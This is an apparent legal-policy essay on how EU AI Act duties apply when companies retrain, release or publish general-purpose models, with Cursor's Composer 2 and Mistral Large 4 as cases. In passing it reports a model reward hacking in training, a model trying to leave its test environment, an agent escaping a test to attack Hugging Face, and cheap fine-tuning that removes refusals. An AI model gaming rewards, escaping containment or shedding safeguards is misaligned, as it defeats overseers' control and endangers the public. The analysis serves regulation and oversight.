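As a possible starting point for "a lot of compute", they mention 10% of the threshold at which the original developer's duties begin, which they describe as very high. With the Act's threshold for systemic risk, that would be 10^24 FLOP. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the Commission's one-third threshold is about 167 times higher. But their approach requires companies to judge for themselves whether they have created an unacceptable risk, and a company with something to hide might judge itself too leniently.

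The one-third criterion is reasonable for ordinary models. The duties for these models concern documentation and training data, and a company that has used little data has little to report. A small fine-tune that greatly improves a model may leave its customers with outdated information, but testing every modified model to prevent this would cost far more than the documentation itself. Compute is much harder to defend as the deciding factor when the duty is to assess and reduce systemic risk, because a modifier can increase that risk with little data or compute. A test based on safeguards and dangerous capabilities would suit that duty better, with compute as one warning sign.

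## A company retrains a model at large scale and becomes its provider

In March 2026 Cursor, a San Francisco company whose code editor uses AI models to write and change programs, released a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further, first on a large data set of mostly code and then by reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

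Cursor did not mention Kimi at the launch. According to Digital Applied (2026), an outside developer recognised Kimi's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, within 24 hours. Cursor then confirmed it. Its vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of "the compute spent on the final model" came from the base, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" (The Indian Express, *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks*, 2026). Moonshot did not object. It said in a statement that Cursor used the model under an authorised commercial partnership, through the hosting company Fireworks AI (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

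If a quarter of the total compute came from the base model, Cursor's training used three times the original compute, or nine times the Commission's one-third threshold. Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May 2026, starts from the same version of Kimi K2.5. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, Cursor says its own training accounts for 85% of the new model's total compute, or 5.7 times the original compute.

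These are the company's own figures, and it is unclear what they include. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports Robinson's figure as a quarter of the "pretraining", and "compute spent" could mean FLOP, chip-hours or money. The figure may also include the compute used to write answers during reinforcement learning, which may not count for an ordinary model. Even so, Cursor would fall below the threshold only if less than a ninth of its stated compute counted. Even if the model had written ten answers for each one Cursor trained on, and none of the compute used to write them counted, about 23% of the stated compute would still count.

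The model also changed in ways that matter under the Commission's general test of a significant change. On CursorBench, Cursor's own set of programming tasks, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. The gain is less certain on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test. Cursor measured 65.1 for Kimi K2.5 and 73.7 for Composer 2, but Moonshot, which developed Kimi K2.5, reports 73.0 for it. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, reports that reinforcement learning raised both the average result and the best result from several attempts. He takes this as a sign that the model learned new solutions, rather than only becoming more consistent at finding ones it could already produce.

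Cursor is probably the provider of Composer 2 if it offers the model to customers in the EU. Its partnership with Moonshot does not change this, because Cursor trained the model for its own product and not on Moonshot's behalf. Cursor would find it hard to argue that a model specialised in coding is no longer a general-purpose model, because the Commission counts code as text, and Composer 2 also answers questions, writes plans and searches the web.

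Cursor's duties would have applied from the first day. Moonshot may have until August 2027 if it placed the earlier Kimi K2 on the Union market before 2 August 2025 and K2.5 counts as the same model. Cursor would also have to publish a summary of the data it added. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on Composer 2.5, lists that data as undisclosed. The AI Office has taken no public position on Cursor, and Mondaq notes that the Commission has not named the companies that received its safety questions in August 2026.

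### When the original is already a systemic-risk model

One of the two ways a modifier can acquire the heavier duties for systemic-risk models depends on the model it starts from. Suppose a company downloads a systemic-risk model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and trains it with another 1.2 × 10^25. That is 40% of the original compute, so the company becomes the provider of the modified model. Under paragraphs 70 and 71 of the European Commission's guidelines, the modified model is also presumed to be a systemic-risk model, and the company must notify the Commission and meet all the duties in Article 55.

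Few companies can afford to retrain a model at this scale. If the original model was trained with just over 10^25 FLOP, a third of that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. On the annex's assumptions for Nvidia H100 chips, that would take about 1.9 million chip-hours, or 11 weeks on 1,000 chips.

An ordinary modifier's duties cover only its modification, but the guidelines rightly do not extend that limit to Article 55. Although a company can describe its own training data separately from the original developer's, it has to test the whole model because it cannot separately test the part of a cyber-attack capability that its own training produced.

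### When the total passes 10^25 FLOP

A modifier can also become the provider of a systemic-risk model even if the original model was not one, because the compute used to train the original weights counts towards the new model's cumulative total (paragraph 121).

Composer 2 is probably an example. One can estimate the compute behind Kimi K2.5 from published figures. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token: Microsoft's *FW Kimi K2.5* gives 1 trillion parameters in total and 32 billion active ones. Only the active parameters belong in the formula. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* says the company trained Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion further tokens to make K2.5, and Digital Applied puts the training of Kimi K2 itself at 15.5 trillion. This gives

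6 × 32 × 10^9 × 30.5 × 10^12 ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP,

or roughly 6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. If Cursor added three times as much, the total is

6 × 10^24 + 1.8 × 10^25 = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Composer 2 would then be presumed to have systemic risk, although Kimi K2.5 was not. The estimate for Kimi K2.5 leaves out Moonshot's reinforcement learning and any private synthetic data. If including these put Kimi K2.5 above 10^25 FLOP as well, Cursor would have the same duties under paragraph 70.

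Robinson's figure of 1.8 × 10^25 operations may be too high. At six operations per active parameter per token, it implies training on more than 90 trillion tokens, three times as many as Moonshot used. Part of the figure may therefore be compute used to generate text, or hours when the chips ran well below peak speed. The total still passes 10^25 if only about 22% of Cursor's stated compute counts, and compute used to generate private training data counts towards this total. The presumption probably applies, but the published figures do not prove it.

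This issue will not arise for Cursor's next model. Cursor says it is training a much larger one from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. Whoever places that model on the market will be its provider in the ordinary way.

### Above 10^25 but below one third

Suppose the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a company adds 30%, or 2.4 × 10^24. The total is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. But the company added less than a third of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the Commission's criterion. The original developer is not responsible for the extra training either, because the lifecycle of its model includes only training that the developer carries out or commissions. If the developer had done the same training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission.

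This gap exists only for some original models. A modification of at most a third can take the total past 10^25 only if

original + original / 3 > 10^25, so original > 7.5 × 10^24.

Within that range, the closer the original model is to the threshold, the less extra training it needs to cross it. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP needs just over 1% more. Kimi K2.5 falls outside the range on the estimate above, but that estimate leaves out some of Moonshot's training, which could easily bring the model inside.

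The gap exists because the criterion is relative to the original model's compute. The company in the example would be a provider under the fixed limit in the April 2025 draft, or under the substitute threshold for modifiers who cannot estimate the original compute.

The Commission could try to close the gap through its case-by-case assessment. Under paragraph 62, the question is whether the modification significantly changed the model's systemic risk. Taking a model past the Act's own compute threshold for presuming systemic risk looks like such a change. This argument is fairly convincing if the modification added 30% more compute, but weak if it added only 1%, which may have put the model over the threshold without making it noticeably more capable.

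The Commission could also rely on the Act itself. Article 51(2) applies the presumption to any general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP, whoever trained it. A company that modifies a model and sells it under its own name also comes close to meeting the Act's definition of a provider. A court might therefore refuse to apply the one-third criterion if doing so would leave a model above the statutory threshold without a responsible provider. This puts the modifier of such a model at greater legal risk than one whose model stays well below 10^25 FLOP.

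Designation alone would not solve the problem, because it determines a model's class but not who its provider is. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from its scientific panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office. If it designates the modified model and the modifier is not a provider, the modifier gains no new duties. If it designates the original model instead, the original developer has to assess that model, and a company that adds 30% is still below the one-third threshold. The Commission would first have to find that the modifier is a provider, and it would then hardly need designation, because the total already triggers the presumption.

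A simpler solution would be to change the guidelines so that a modifier also becomes a provider when its training takes the model's total training compute past 10^25 FLOP. Requiring the modification to use at least a minimum share of the original compute, such as 10%, would exclude trivial cases.

### Assessing a model that someone else trained

A modifier that holds the weights can elicit the model's capabilities much as the original developer could, but it may not know what the original training data contained. If the data included a benchmark's questions, the model's score on that benchmark will overstate its ability. If someone planted a behaviour that only a particular phrase triggers, ordinary tests may never reveal it. The modifier also may not know which dangerous material the developer filtered out, or which safeguards the developer tried and abandoned.

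A company can reduce the problem of leaked questions by testing models on private material, as Cursor did when choosing a base model. Cursor compared Kimi K2.5 with two other open models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, partly by measuring how well each predicted Cursor's private code, which none of them could have seen. The comparison measured only how useful each model would be for coding, but a modifier could write private tests for dangerous capabilities in the same way.

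In that comparison, Cursor deliberately ignored benchmarks for coding agents. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that coding agents' abilities "can drastically change during the RL stage" (reinforcement learning). This supports the Commission's view that an original provider cannot foresee how large modifications will change the risk. It also means Cursor could not have relied on Moonshot's test results, even if Moonshot had shared all of them.

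The modifier sees behavior that the original developer does not. During reinforcement learning, Cursor noticed that its model had begun to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal and ignore its other tools. Cursor sometimes added new rewards to correct such habits. According to The Indian Express, Cursor also warned that training on synthetic tasks had made Composer 2.5 more prone to reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Cursor found cases of reward hacking with automated monitoring. Such observations belong in a systemic-risk assessment, because a model that cheats in training may also cheat in a safety test.

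No such assessment is public. The technical report for Composer 2 includes neither the total compute in FLOP nor an analysis of systemic risks. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that Composer 2.5 was released without a system card. Cursor may have sent these documents to the AI Office without publishing them.

A modifier that has signed the Code might want to use the lighter route for "similarly safe or safer" models, with the original as its safe reference model. It would then need as much information about the original's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards as a full assessment requires. The weights provide only part of this. The modifier would normally have to get the rest from the original developer, so it should ask for that information in the contract, as Cursor could have done in its partnership with Moonshot.

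A reference model released after July 2025 must also have a Model Report, which the provider of a model below 10^25 FLOP normally has no duty to produce. A recent ordinary model will therefore rarely qualify as the reference for a systemic-risk model built from it. Materially higher scores on the relevant benchmarks rule out the lighter route as well, and a company that uses three times the original compute usually does so to raise scores.

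### Notifying the Commission and contesting the classification

A company whose modification will exceed the relevant threshold must notify the Commission on the same timetable as any other provider. Under paragraph 32, the notification must give the amount of compute that triggered the duty, to two significant figures, and explain how the company estimated it. (Paragraph 71 mistakenly refers to paragraph 31 for these details.) If the original was already a systemic-risk model, the triggering amount is presumably the compute used for the modification. Otherwise it is the cumulative total, so the company also needs a figure for the original model's compute.

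If the company does not notify, the Commission can designate the model and impose a fine. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, not from the date of the decision.

A modifier that considers the classification wrong must say so in its notification and provide evidence (paragraphs 33 to 42). The usual argument is that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The modifier should include actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the number of training examples and how the data was selected. A modifier can supply benchmark results as easily as anyone else, but it may know little about the data used to train the original model.

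The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a company with a model at 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance than one with a model at 2.4 × 10^25. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the company a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when the company learns of the decision.

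In March 2026, Cursor would have had difficulty arguing that Composer 2 was not among the most advanced models. It advertised Composer 2 as a "frontier-level coding model" and published a table in which the model scored above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on CursorBench. Cursor could have replied that these results cover only programming and that the model is weaker at other tasks, but it would have needed tests to show this. A company that modifies an old systemic-risk model has a stronger case, because a model that was among the most advanced two years ago may no longer be, even after 40% more training.

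### Keeping the modified model in-house

A company can have these obligations even if it never releases the model. Under the last example in paragraph 53, internal use counts as placing the model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the Union.

Suppose a logistics company in Rotterdam retrains a model with enough compute to exceed the one-third threshold and lets only its own staff use it. If they use it to search old correspondence, the company has no duties as a model provider. If the model plans the deliveries that customers pay for, it is probably essential to the service, in which case the duties apply. They also apply if the model decides which employees to dismiss, because that affects the employees' rights.

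The word "essential" is open to dispute. If Cursor had kept Composer 2 for its own programmers, it could have argued that they would have managed without the model, as they did before. That would be hard to believe, given how much Cursor had spent on training it.

The legal basis for this example is also open to challenge. Article 3(10) of the Act refers to supplying a model for distribution or use on the Union market, and a company that keeps a model to itself does not supply it to anyone. The Commission can cite recital 97, which makes the same distinction for internal processes, but a recital that helps to interpret an article cannot extend it beyond its wording.

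The exemption depends on what the company does with the model, so it can cover a very dangerous one. A security company could retrain a model to be excellent at breaking into computers and have no obligations under Chapter V if it used the model only for internal research. Thieves could still steal the weights, or the model could reach outside systems during an experiment, as the agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did after escaping from a test. If the security company later decides to sell access in the EU, it may have to notify the Commission well before the first customer uses the model.

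## A developer publishes model weights: which duties fall away and which remain

Mistral, a Paris company that has signed the Code, publishes the weights of small and very large models. Its three Ministral models have between 3 and 14 billion parameters and are licensed under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral 3*. In October 2026, it published the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters.

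Even the largest Ministral model would need about 120 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, so it is almost certainly a general-purpose model without systemic risk. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt the provider of such a model from three duties if the provider meets certain conditions. The provider of a systemic-risk model gets no exemption, no matter how openly it publishes the model.

| Duty | Ordinary model that meets the open-source conditions | Ordinary open-weight model that does not meet them | Open-weight systemic-risk model |
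|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the Union, for providers from outside it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reporting and the other systemic-risk duties | No | No | Yes |

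According to the European Commission, the exemption exists because open models contribute to research and the economy, and because publishing a model provides transparency (paragraph 74). But published weights do not show which books or websites the developer used for training, or whether it respected rightsholders who had reserved their rights. The copyright policy and the summary therefore remain compulsory (paragraph 75).

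### Which licences qualify

The licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If one of these rights is missing, the provider loses the whole exemption. Under paragraphs 79 to 82, anyone must be able to obtain the model free of charge, but the developer may verify users' identity for safety reasons if the checks do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. The developer may require users to credit it and to pass the model on under the same or comparable terms, but it may not otherwise use its intellectual property rights to restrict what users do.

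The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences meet these conditions because they require little more than keeping the copyright and licence notices. They also let a company sell a modified version under closed terms.

Meta's Llama licence does not qualify for the open-source exemption. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask Meta for a separate licence, and the European Commission lists limits on the number of users among its examples of disqualifying terms (paragraph 83). The limit affects only a few of Meta's largest competitors, but because of it Meta must provide documentation to small companies too. Llama 4's terms also withhold rights from companies based in the EU, which is a second reason the licence does not qualify.

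Licences that allow only non-commercial use fail as well. Mistral has used one, the Non-Production License. Its usage clause, which appears in mrfakename's thread *License* on Hugging Face, allows only testing, research, evaluation and personal use, and forbids supplying the model in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The Mistral AI Research License lets people distribute modified versions under different terms, but only within its limits on use, so it fails too.

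A licence's name is not a reliable guide to its terms. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) begins much like the ordinary MIT licence but excludes companies with consolidated monthly revenue above $20 million. Paragraph 83 mentions limits on users rather than revenue, but it only lists examples, and a revenue limit is just as incompatible with free use for everyone. Laurent (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses*, counts at least eight major vendors of commercially relevant open-weight models and finds that no two of these model families have identical licence terms.

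Mistral Large 4's licence lets companies train the model further and use it commercially, but they need a separate commercial licence to offer it to others as a service, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The Commission's list of disqualifying terms includes separate commercial licences for specific uses, so Mistral would have to write the documentation even if the model turned out to have no systemic risk. Mistral AI's *Models Overview* calls the model "open-weight" and does not claim it is open source.

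Safety restrictions are harder to judge. Paragraph 80 allows no limits on use except attribution and sharing under the same terms, but paragraph 84 also permits terms that exclude uses with a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. A ban on developing biological weapons should qualify. A clause that lets the developer forbid any use it considers harmful probably would not, because users could not tell in advance what it covered.

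### Money and published information

A suitable licence is not enough if the developer makes people pay for the model in some other way. The European Commission gives these examples of monetisation in paragraphs 86 and 87:

- the model is free for academics, but commercial or large-scale users have to pay;
- users must buy support, training or maintenance, or the model does not work without a paid service;
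- the developer offers the model only on its own platform and charges for access or shows paid advertisements;
- users have to hand over personal data, unless the developer needs it strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially from it.

Developers may sell optional services. Mistral, for example, can publish a Ministral model on Hugging Face, run the same model for paying customers, and sell a premium version with extra tools, as long as the published model remains free and usable without the paid services. The Commission also disregards payments between microenterprises, which EU law defines as firms with fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million.

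Finally, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information about the model's use, so a developer that uploads only the weights and a licence does not qualify. The information must cover at least the types of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and what other companies need to build the model into their systems (paragraph 92).

Much of this would also have gone into the documentation for those companies, so they lose less from the exemption than it appears from the table. They mainly lose information on the origin and selection of the training data. The AI Office loses more, since an exempt provider does not have to document how it trained and tested the model.

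The exemption can also end after release. If the provider's further training takes the model past 10^25 FLOP, or the Commission designates it as a systemic-risk model, the provider must write the missing documentation. A developer whose model is near the threshold should therefore keep records of its training and testing from the start.

### Which open models exceed 10^25 FLOP

Few developers publish their total training compute, but some publish enough information to estimate it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The annex's formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk. Meta released it in July 2024 and has until August 2027 to comply.

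When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it reported that the training run had taken 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. With the annex's peak speed and a utilisation of 50%, this is

2.1 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

The result would stay below the threshold even at 100% utilisation. OpenAI might still have exceeded the threshold if it used a great deal of additional compute to generate private training data, because that compute also counts. Since the model is licensed under Apache 2.0, it probably qualifies for the exemption.

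Mistral Large 4 is the hardest case. Like Kimi K2.5, it uses only some of its parameters on each token. The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* gives 49 billion active parameters, whereas news.at takes a figure of about 52 billion from the model card, the description published with the weights. With 49 billion, the model reaches 10^25 FLOP after

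10^25 / (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 34 trillion tokens.

With 52 billion parameters, about 32 trillion training tokens are enough to reach the threshold. Mistral does not seem to have published its token count, but two much smaller models in the Commission's annex were trained on 36 trillion, so a count in this range is plausible.

One can also estimate the training compute from the hardware. The Tribune reports that Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, and StartupCafe's *Startup-ul francez Mistral lansează un nou model de inteligenţă artificială* gives a rounded 4,000 chips and a training time of two months. If 3,800 chips ran for 61 days, each had to perform about 5 × 10^14 operations per second to reach the threshold, which is the rate the annex assumes for an H100 at 50% utilisation. Blackwell chips have about two and a half times the peak speed of an H100, so about 20% utilisation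 would have been enough.

At 50% utilisation, the total would be about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That would correspond to some 85 trillion tokens, which is unusually large, so the chips probably ran less efficiently or spent part of the time generating text. Mistral Large 4 is therefore probably above the threshold, but perhaps only slightly, and the published figures do not rule out a total just below it.

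| Model | Published basis | Estimated compute in FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Mistral Large 4 | 3,800 Blackwell chips, two months | 1 × 10^25 at 20% utilisation, 2.5 × 10^25 at 50% | Probably |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3,000 H200 chips, duration unknown | 10^25 after 78 days at 50% utilisation | Unclear |
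| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion active parameters, about 30.5 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10^24, without some of the training | Probably not |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million H100 hours | 3.7 × 10^24 | Probably not |

Mistral Large 3 is also released under the Apache 2.0 licence. Its provider is exempt if the training compute stayed below the threshold, but must meet the full set of duties if a few more weeks of training pushed the compute above it.

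If Mistral expected Large 4 to pass 10^25 FLOP, it had to notify the Commission, probably before training began. Mistral does not appear to have announced a notification, and news.at found nothing in the company's documents about the model's classification. Mistral may still have notified the Commission, because providers do not have to make their notifications public. However, Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models.

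### Before the weights of a systemic-risk model come out

If Mistral Large 4 is a systemic-risk model, Mistral had to complete the full assessment in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) before it first offered the model in the Union. Appendix 1.3.3 of the Code lists possible sources of systemic risk, including how a developer releases a model, how easily someone can remove its safeguards, how many people use it, and how many capable and motivated people might misuse it. Publishing weights affects all of these.

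Under Measure 5.1, safeguards must be robust enough for the chosen form of release, including against people who fine-tune the model to defeat them. The Code's examples of safeguards differ greatly in how well they work for an open model:

- Filters on inputs and outputs work where the developer runs the model, but someone who downloads it can leave them out.
- Training the model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights, but another user can reverse it with further training.
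- Removing dangerous material from the training data should last longer, because an attacker has to find the material and teach it to the model.
- Staged access delays the moment when the developer loses control, and gives it time to find problems first.

Mistral staged access to Large 4, offering it through its API from 6 October 2026 and publishing the weights on 29 October. Between those dates, cybersecurity experts and government authorities were to test a version with fewer safety restrictions, according to CNA's *France's Mistral launches AI model it says outperforms some Chinese rivals*. This resembles the Code's example of initially withholding the weights from download.

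Staged access is useful only if the developer is willing to withhold the weights when testers find a serious problem. Mistral had already publicly promised to publish them by the end of the month, so withholding them would have meant breaking that promise. The preview also lasted only 17 business days, whereas at least 20 are appropriate for most evaluations under the Code. However, Mistral may have done most of its testing earlier, and the Code does not require the 20 days to fall within a preview.

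Mistral reported that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyber-attacks. That figure covers only the model as published, not versions that others have retrained. Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, also told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that the company had prevented it, as CNA reported. Once the weights are public, containment is up to each user, and some will not provide any.

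The developer of a closed model can justify accepting its risks partly by planning to restrict access if something changes, but the developer of an open model cannot. Suppose a developer considers the risk acceptable only because current scaffolds are too poor for the model to run a cyber-attack by itself, and it expects better ones within a year. It could offer the model through an API and watch for better scaffolds, but it should not publish the weights, because Measure 4.2 also covers risks that will foreseeably soon become unacceptable. For the same reason, an open model needs a wider safety margin than a closed one with the same test results.

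### When the security duties end

Under Commitment 6, the developer must protect the weights against theft until it publishes or securely deletes them. A leak before publication would end the staged release. Once the weights are published, there is no reason to steal them because anyone can download them.

The duty applies separately to each version of a model, because the glossary by Samwald and colleagues defines "model" as a single version for the comparisons under Commitment 6. news.at reports that selected partners, such as Orange Cyberdefense, receive a specialised variant of Mistral Large 4. Mistral should continue to protect that variant's weights if it has not published them. A developer should also protect the weights of a version without safeguards that it keeps for testing, and of any later version that it has trained further but not yet released.

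A model is also exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one open-weight model. The exemption covers closed models too, so one company's release can relieve its competitors of their security commitments under the Code. The reasoning is that an attacker has little reason to steal a model when a better one can be downloaded.

However, the Code does not specify how to compare capabilities. According to news.at, Mistral's model card places open Chinese models ahead of Large 4 in an overall index by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. On that measure, the model may have been exempt even before its release. But Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, claimed that it was ahead of the Chinese models in some areas, including cyber. If he is right, thieves interested in cyber-attacks would have had a reason to steal it. The Code's purpose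 supports comparing the capabilities relevant to each systemic risk, so a model that leads in cyber-attack skills should not be exempt just because it ranks lower overall.

The exemption exists only in the Code. Article 55 of the Act requires adequate cybersecurity for every systemic-risk model, with no exception for weaker ones. A company that has not signed the Code would have to argue that very light protection can be "adequate" for a weaker model.

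### Monitoring a model on other people's computers

A developer must still monitor a model after publishing its weights. The developer of a closed model can look for misuse in its own logs, but when someone runs a downloaded copy of a published model, the developer does not receive the prompts or answers.

Most of the other methods in Measure 3.5 still work. The developer can search software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of its model, collect feedback, pay people who report flaws, and support outside research. It can also follow public leaderboards to see whether modified versions have become much more capable. If it monitors the model in its own products, the customers it sees may not be typical of all users, because someone planning a crime has good reason to use a private copy.

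Publishing the weights makes it easier to give independent evaluators the free access they are due, because they can download the model. The developer can provide the version with the fewest safeguards through a restricted API instead, since publishing that version would make misuse easier.

It is not clear how long monitoring must continue. Samwald and colleagues define it as lasting until the model's "retirement" from being made available on the market. But Mistral might delete Large 4 from Hugging Face in 2028 while other companies continue to offer copies. If only Mistral's own offer counts, the duty would end while people are still using the model, whereas if any offer counts, Mistral could have to monitor it indefinitely. The purpose of monitoring supports the longer period, but a developer might reasonably do less as the model becomes outdated.

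The developer must also report serious incidents. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

Each period starts when the developer learns, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. For an open model, this may happen months after the event or not at all, because an attacker can rename the model, fine-tune it and remove any watermark, and the victim may see only the resulting malware.

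Measure 9.1 requires signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users, modifiers and companies that build on the model how to report incidents. Honest companies may use these channels, but attackers will not. The final report should include the inputs that led to the incident. The developer of an open model often cannot obtain them, and then has to record in the report what it doesn't know.

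### Why a recall cannot reach every copy

If a model's risks become unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary. The Commission can also request a recall. The developer of a closed model can switch off access within minutes.

Mistral could remove the weights of Large 4 from Hugging Face, stop serving the model through its API and ask known customers to delete their copies. But it could not delete the copies on other people's computers, or even find most of them, and other websites might still offer the weights for download.

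Changing the licence on published weights does little to prevent misuse. Apache 2.0 grants its copyright licence irrevocably, so a developer that has used it cannot withdraw permission from people who comply with its terms. Other licences may allow termination, but criminals would ignore the termination.

A recall would not take the original weights away from someone determined to keep them, but it could reduce the number of ordinary users and would warn companies that have built the model into their products. The developer can also publish a safer version or tools that help others detect misuse, which Measure 5.1 mentions as a possible safeguard.

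### Arguments about the exemption

Supporters of open models argue that anyone can test such a model, adapt it and run it without sending confidential data to its developer, and that the developer cannot later raise the price or shut the model off. According to The Tribune, Mistral makes this case for cybersecurity, where organisations can run the model under their own policies. Its co-founder Guillaume Lample says Large 4 could help companies and governments defend themselves against attackers who get around the safeguards of closed models, StartupCafe reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to their most cyber-capable systems, so some defenders may have few alternatives.

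Supporters of the exemption can also point to the cost of compliance for ordinary models. A university group or a few volunteers who give a model away earn nothing from it to pay for documentation, and might not publish it if they had to document it. The exemption spares them most of the paperwork but keeps the two duties that protect rightsholders.

Critics can reply that the exemption does not depend on need, since a large company qualifies on the same terms as a group of volunteers and may sell a premium version of the same model. The conditions also require less openness than some open-source advocates do. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024 that requires the training code and detailed information about the data. Under the Act, a developer can keep the training code secret and publish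 only a summary of the training content.

There is little evidence on costs, but Blankvoort and colleagues gave good marks to the small Apertus team's training-data summary, which gives the critics some support. However, the summary is only one duty, and full technical documentation takes more work.

The exemption from appointing a representative in the Union is the hardest to defend. It benefits only developers outside the Union, for whom the AI Office most needs a local contact. An exempt developer in China or the United States still owes a copyright policy and a summary of its training content, but if it ignores a letter from the AI Office, the Office has nobody in the Union to approach. Appointing a representative costs much less than documenting a model, and large companies could easily afford it. The exemption from informing downstream companies is easier to defend, because the developer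 has to publish most of that information anyway.

For systemic-risk models, people disagree about whether an open release increases risk. Supporters argue that a new model adds little risk if people can already download an equally capable one. The Code accepts this reasoning for protection against theft, and in part for the assessment, since a signatory can use an open model as its safe reference model. Critics answer that developers could each justify a small step beyond the last open model until the total increase was large. The Code limits this by requiring a full assessment of recent reference models. But DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish some of the strongest open models, have not signed the Code, and signatories measure their own models against theirs under Commitment 6.

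## Someone removes the safeguards of a published model at little cost

Suppose a developer trains a 100-billion-parameter systemic-risk model on 30 trillion tokens, teaches it to refuse requests for help with weapons or cyber-attacks, and publishes the weights. A hobbyist downloads them, trains the model on another 10 million tokens until it stops refusing, and posts the result on Hugging Face under a new name.

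By the annex's formula, the developer used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the hobbyist 6 × 10^18, one three-millionth as much. A single Nvidia H100 running at half its peak speed could do the hobbyist's computation in less than four hours, although holding a model of this size would take several chips. To reach the one-third criterion, the hobbyist would have to train on 10 trillion tokens, a million times as many as they used.

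### Whether the hobbyist becomes a provider

Under the general test in paragraph 62 of the guidelines, a significant change in systemic risk is enough to make a modifier a provider. The hobbyist has hardly changed what the model can do, because the model already contained the information needed to answer the requests it refused. But anyone can now get those answers, so the systemic risk may have risen significantly.

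On the wording alone, the general test prevails over the one-third criterion, because that criterion is only "indicative". The hobbyist could then be the provider of a systemic-risk model and have all of that provider's duties.

This is open to dispute even under the general test, because it depends on how one measures the original model's risk. With its refusals in place, the original looks much safer than the hobbyist's version. However, Samwald and colleagues count versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the systemic-risk class. If the original's risk already includes that of a version without refusals, the hobbyist has only made such a version easier to get, by letting people who lack the skill to retrain a model download one. That matters less if several such versions are already available.

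A strict general test would also affect companies that mean no harm. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a company fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose and weakens its safeguards. If the Lisbon company did this to a systemic-risk model by training it on a few court decisions, the company could acquire all the systemic-risk duties and might not know that the safeguards had weakened.

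The hobbyist may also fall outside the Act because a private individual can be a provider only by supplying the model "in the course of a commercial activity", as the European Commission notes in paragraph 49. Posting a model for fun probably does not meet this condition, but selling access to it or using it to advertise a consulting business probably does.

The compute indicator should take precedence for hobbyists. A private person cannot carry out a four-week evaluation or hire independent evaluators, and a duty to write a report will not stop someone who wants to spread an unrestricted model. The AI Office would also have to find and supervise a large number of people, many of them anonymous or outside the Union.

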